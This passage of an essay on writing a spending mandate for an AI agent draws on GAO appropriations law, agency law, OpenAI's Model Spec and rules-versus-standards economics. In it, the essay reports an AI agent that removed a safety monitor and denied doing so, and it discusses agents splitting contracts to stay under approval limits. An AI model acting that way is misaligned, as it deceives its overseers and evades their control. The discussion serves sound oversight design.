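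Clause 7 uses facts that a reviewer can check against an invoice. With the simplest wording, "ask if you are unsure", a reviewer would have to work out how sure the agent had been. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent must ask about fare increases "near" the cap, which creates a similar problem.

The agent asks about one action at a time because Pochampally found that a plain "yes" may not answer a question with several parts. The price and the seven days are there because an approval can go out of date. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that an agent has prepared but not sent when the recipient's contact details change. The clause's last sentence covers a director who is on holiday and may not reply, unlike the simulated user in AuthorizationBench, who always did.

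> 8. *Reasons.* Before committing more than $500, the agent records what it will do, which clause allows it and how it helps the meeting. The agent may not edit this record later. A reviewer judges whether the reason was reasonable, even if they would have chosen differently.

This combines GAO's administrative determination with its range of discretion. A record made at the time avoids late explanations like the Capitol Police's explanation of "emergency situations".

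The reason an agent records may be false. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions OpenAI's report that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The reviewer should therefore get payment records from the bank and messages from the email system, and use the agent's entries only as evidence of its reasons.

### How rulings amend the text

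> 9. *Rulings.* The director answers questions about this text's scope in writing, with a reason, and adds each answer to the clause it explains. Answers apply to later actions. An agent that reasonably relied on the text or an earlier answer has not broken the mandate. Answers lapse after this meeting unless the director renews them.

This clause is modeled on GAO's published decisions and on the protection the law gives officials who follow an advance decision. The expiry date is meant to stop a mistaken answer from lasting as long as the ruling against business cards did.

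OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar case for rulings by comparing a written constitution with case law. A constitution cannot anticipate every case, so a working system also needs explicit decisions on the awkward ones. The Model Spec's nearest equivalent to case law is its examples of good and bad responses, which OpenAI tries to place close to the line between the two. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples are too clear-cut to teach the reader anything about difficult cases, because several considerations already point to the same answer. A ruling that the agent may order lunch would likewise teach a reviewer nothing about difficult cases.

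### Eight actions under the first and last versions

The numbers in brackets refer to clauses.

| Proposed action | One-line version | Nine-clause version |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a facilitator for the second day ($1,400, refundable) | Probably in scope | In scope (2), with a recorded reason (8) |
| Pay a sound company in two instalments of $2,000 | In scope | Ask first, because they count as $4,000 (6, 7) |
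| Spend $9,800 on food because the hall was cheap | In scope | Out of scope (6) |
| Upload officers' dietary details to a free seating-plan website | Unclear | Out of scope (3) |
| Book rooms through a site that pays the agent's developer commission | Unclear | Out of scope unless the director has agreed in writing (5) |
| Cancel a colleague's booking to free a better room | Unclear | Out of scope (3) |
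| Pay the hotel again after no confirmation arrives | Unclear | Out of scope until the agent has checked the first payment (6) |
| Take the officers bowling the evening before the vote ($1,800, refundable) | Unclear | Still unclear (2) |

Nobody has tested these answers on real reviewers. A director could easily do so by giving ten colleagues both versions and the list of actions, then using the formula from Dong et al. to score their disagreement.

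Under the one-line version, reviewers would probably all approve the instalments and the food. The longer text changes those answers but doesn't make them easier to decide. It helps mainly with the five "unclear" cases, and it settles four of them by giving the reviewer a fact to check, such as who received the dietary details.

The bowling trip is different because no clause mentions anything like it. It is cheap enough and refundable, so the agent doesn't have to ask. It is in scope only if bowling "helps the officers reach agreement". One reviewer may think that people who have spent an evening together will compromise more easily the next day. Another may object that the same reasoning would allow a weekend in the mountains. GAO's necessary-expense test is similarly unclear about cases between a "direct contribution" and a relationship that is too "attenuated".

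The agent's recorded reason may help reviewers decide whether the bowling trip was in scope. More of them would accept the trip as reasonable if the agent wrote that the officers' last vote failed because the branches distrusted each other. If the agent recorded no reason, a reviewer can find a breach of clause 8 without deciding whether the trip was in scope.

The director could add "no social events" to clause 3. But that might also exclude a shared dinner, and the director would then have to define a social event.

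### The law of agency and OpenAI's limits on autonomy

Most principals give much shorter instructions and let general rules fill the gaps. For human agents in the United States, the main summary of those rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 2006. Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and also what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words, conduct and objectives when deciding what to do.

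This is close to the 1927 rule on incidental expenses, but a reviewer needs different evidence to apply it. GAO looks for words that Congress enacted, and a committee report can't add a condition to them. Under the Restatement, a remark the director made in the corridor can count as evidence. If the agent knows that the director uses a word in an unusual sense, that sense applies.

The Restatement's approach is fairer to an employee who has worked with the director for years, but it is harder on an outside reviewer, who has to find out what the two of them said to each other. Clause 9 follows GAO by requiring the director to put answers in writing, so an agent that hears something important in conversation should ask for a written version.

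The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent, so Section 2.02 is only a model for an AI system's mandate.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, both added to the Model Spec in September 2025. Under the first, the model works like a consultant with a "Scope of Work" and may act only if the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The second requires the model to minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and cause as little disruption as possible.

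The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can act well in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and that they must also remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

The new version also changes the principle on side effects from a root rule, which nobody could override in a conversation, to a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment from Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

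"Implicit agreement" raises the same difficulty as "incidental". A user who asks for a meeting has implicitly agreed to some unlisted steps, but two reviewers could disagree about whether bowling is one of them. OpenAI acknowledges that side effects call for judgement and describes its guidance on them as a rubric, a list of considerations that the model must weigh against finishing the task quickly and well.

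The Restatement covers every kind of agency and the Model Spec covers all of OpenAI's users, so neither could include a term as specific as a $9,000 limit on food. But the Model Spec's list of actions, subgoals and costs is a useful checklist for someone writing a particular mandate, and the Restatement's rule is a sensible way to answer questions the mandate doesn't cover.

### When it pays to decide in advance

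Writing nine clauses takes time, and some of them may never matter. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed when lawmakers should do this work in advance. He distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, from standards, which leave much of the content for a court to decide afterwards. "No more than $9,000 on food" is a rule, while "a reasonable amount on food" is a standard.

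A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more every time someone uses it. The person acting has to predict what a court will think, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and the court then has to work out the answer. A rule is therefore more likely to be worthwhile if the same question comes up often. Ignoring the cost of wrong answers for the moment, a rule saves time overall if

N × (a + q × v) > D

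Here *N* is the number of times the question comes up, *a* is the time the rule saves the agent each time, *v* is the time it saves the reviewer per review, *q* is the share of occasions that someone reviews, and *D* is the extra time needed to write the rule.

Suppose the director needs an hour to write a workable rule on social events. Each time the question comes up, the rule would save the agent 4 minutes. It would also save the director 18 minutes in each case the director reviews, which is one in three. The average saving is 4 + 18/3 = 10 minutes, so the rule saves more time than it takes to write only if the question comes up more than six times. An association that holds one such meeting a year should probably leave bowling to judgement. If 40 branches used the same mandate for their own meetings, the rule could save more time than it took to write within the first year.

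Kaplow argued that people can learn what a rule requires more easily than they can predict how a court will apply a standard, so they are more likely to comply with a rule. But a rule can give the wrong result in cases its author did not foresee. For example, a ban on social events would stop a trip that might have saved the vote.

Kaplow also objected to the common assumption that rules are simple and standards are subtle. A rule on social events could depend on cost, timing and who attends, and a court could apply a standard while considering only one fact. If "no social events" is too crude, the director can write a more detailed rule, but that takes longer, which increases D.

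A company can give one text to thousands of AI agents, which makes N very large, so even a small saving on each occasion justifies a lot of drafting. OpenAI gives a related argument for detailed policies: they replace many separate judgements and make a model's behaviour vary less between similar requests. It also argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and more widely used. But if the rule is wrong, thousands of agents will repeat the mistake.

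A standard also relies on someone reviewing the action afterwards, which is little use if the agent has already leaked the dietary details. Having the agent ask first is a compromise between the two, because the director doesn't have to foresee the question but still answers it before the agent acts. Clause 7 therefore requires the agent to ask before making large or unrecoverable payments, and leaves most smaller ones to later review.

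### Objections to long mandates

The first mandate had nine words, and the final one has roughly 500. A critic could say that every added word gives the agent something to exploit. An agent forbidden to buy alcohol may conclude that it can buy cigars, and one that must ask about anything over $3,000 may sign several contracts for $2,990 each. GAO has the same complaint about officials who design an event around its rules on free meals.

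Clause 2 deals with the cigars by requiring the agent to have a positive reason for anything the text doesn't name. It can't prevent contracts for $2,990, though each would still have to serve the meeting and fit within the $40,000. Short texts have had the same problem. For example, the Defense Department built airstrips with money for "operation and maintenance".

A long mandate can make reviewers disagree even if the agent is honest. In Berlin and Swanda's study, people applying a very long definition of non-violent crime disagreed with each other far more than AI models did. A director should therefore remove clauses that are unlikely to settle any case. For example, if the agent has no access to colleagues' bookings, the director can cut most of item 3(c).

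Another objection is that an agent that keeps asking saves the principal no work. Under clause 7, the agent would probably ask about the hotel, the caterer, the sound company and perhaps two or three payments it can't recover. Half a dozen questions in four months seems tolerable. If the limit were $50, the director would get dozens of requests and might start approving them without reading them.

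Software can reduce the number of questions an agent asks its user. Zhou and Zhang describe one system in which users make reusable decisions to allow an action, forbid it or have the agent ask first. Another applies standing rules first and passes only the remaining cases to an assistant that can consult the user. A third steers the agent towards plans that need fewer approvals. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a commercial version for "dots", the company's always-on agents, in which users define what the agent may do on its own.

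Discouraging an agent from asking questions may also distort its choices. It might hire three small caterers to avoid asking about one large one, even if the large one would be better. A director who noticed this could apply the $3,000 limit to each kind of service instead of each supplier.

An agent can also obey every clause and still frustrate the director. No clause mentions the timetable, so the agent could schedule the vote for 5 p.m. on the second day, after half the officers have left for the airport.

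The new Model Spec warns against two ways of handling such gaps. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should instead point out what the user may have overlooked, without treating its guess about what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

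Clause 4 handles this by letting the purpose restrict the agent but not free it from a limit. The agent may not schedule a vote that half the officers will miss, because that would defeat the purpose of the meeting. But if it thinks spending $600 over the food limit on a second lunch would keep everyone there for the vote, it has to ask the director to change the text first. The Restatement supports the restriction, since an agent who knows what the principal meant can't rely on another meaning of the words.

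Under this arrangement, even an agent that is right about the lunch has to wait for an answer. The arrangement also assumes that the agent is trying to follow the mandate. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, according to Constantin. For the most important limits, the director can also use technical permission, for example by giving the agent a payment card with a $40,000 limit.
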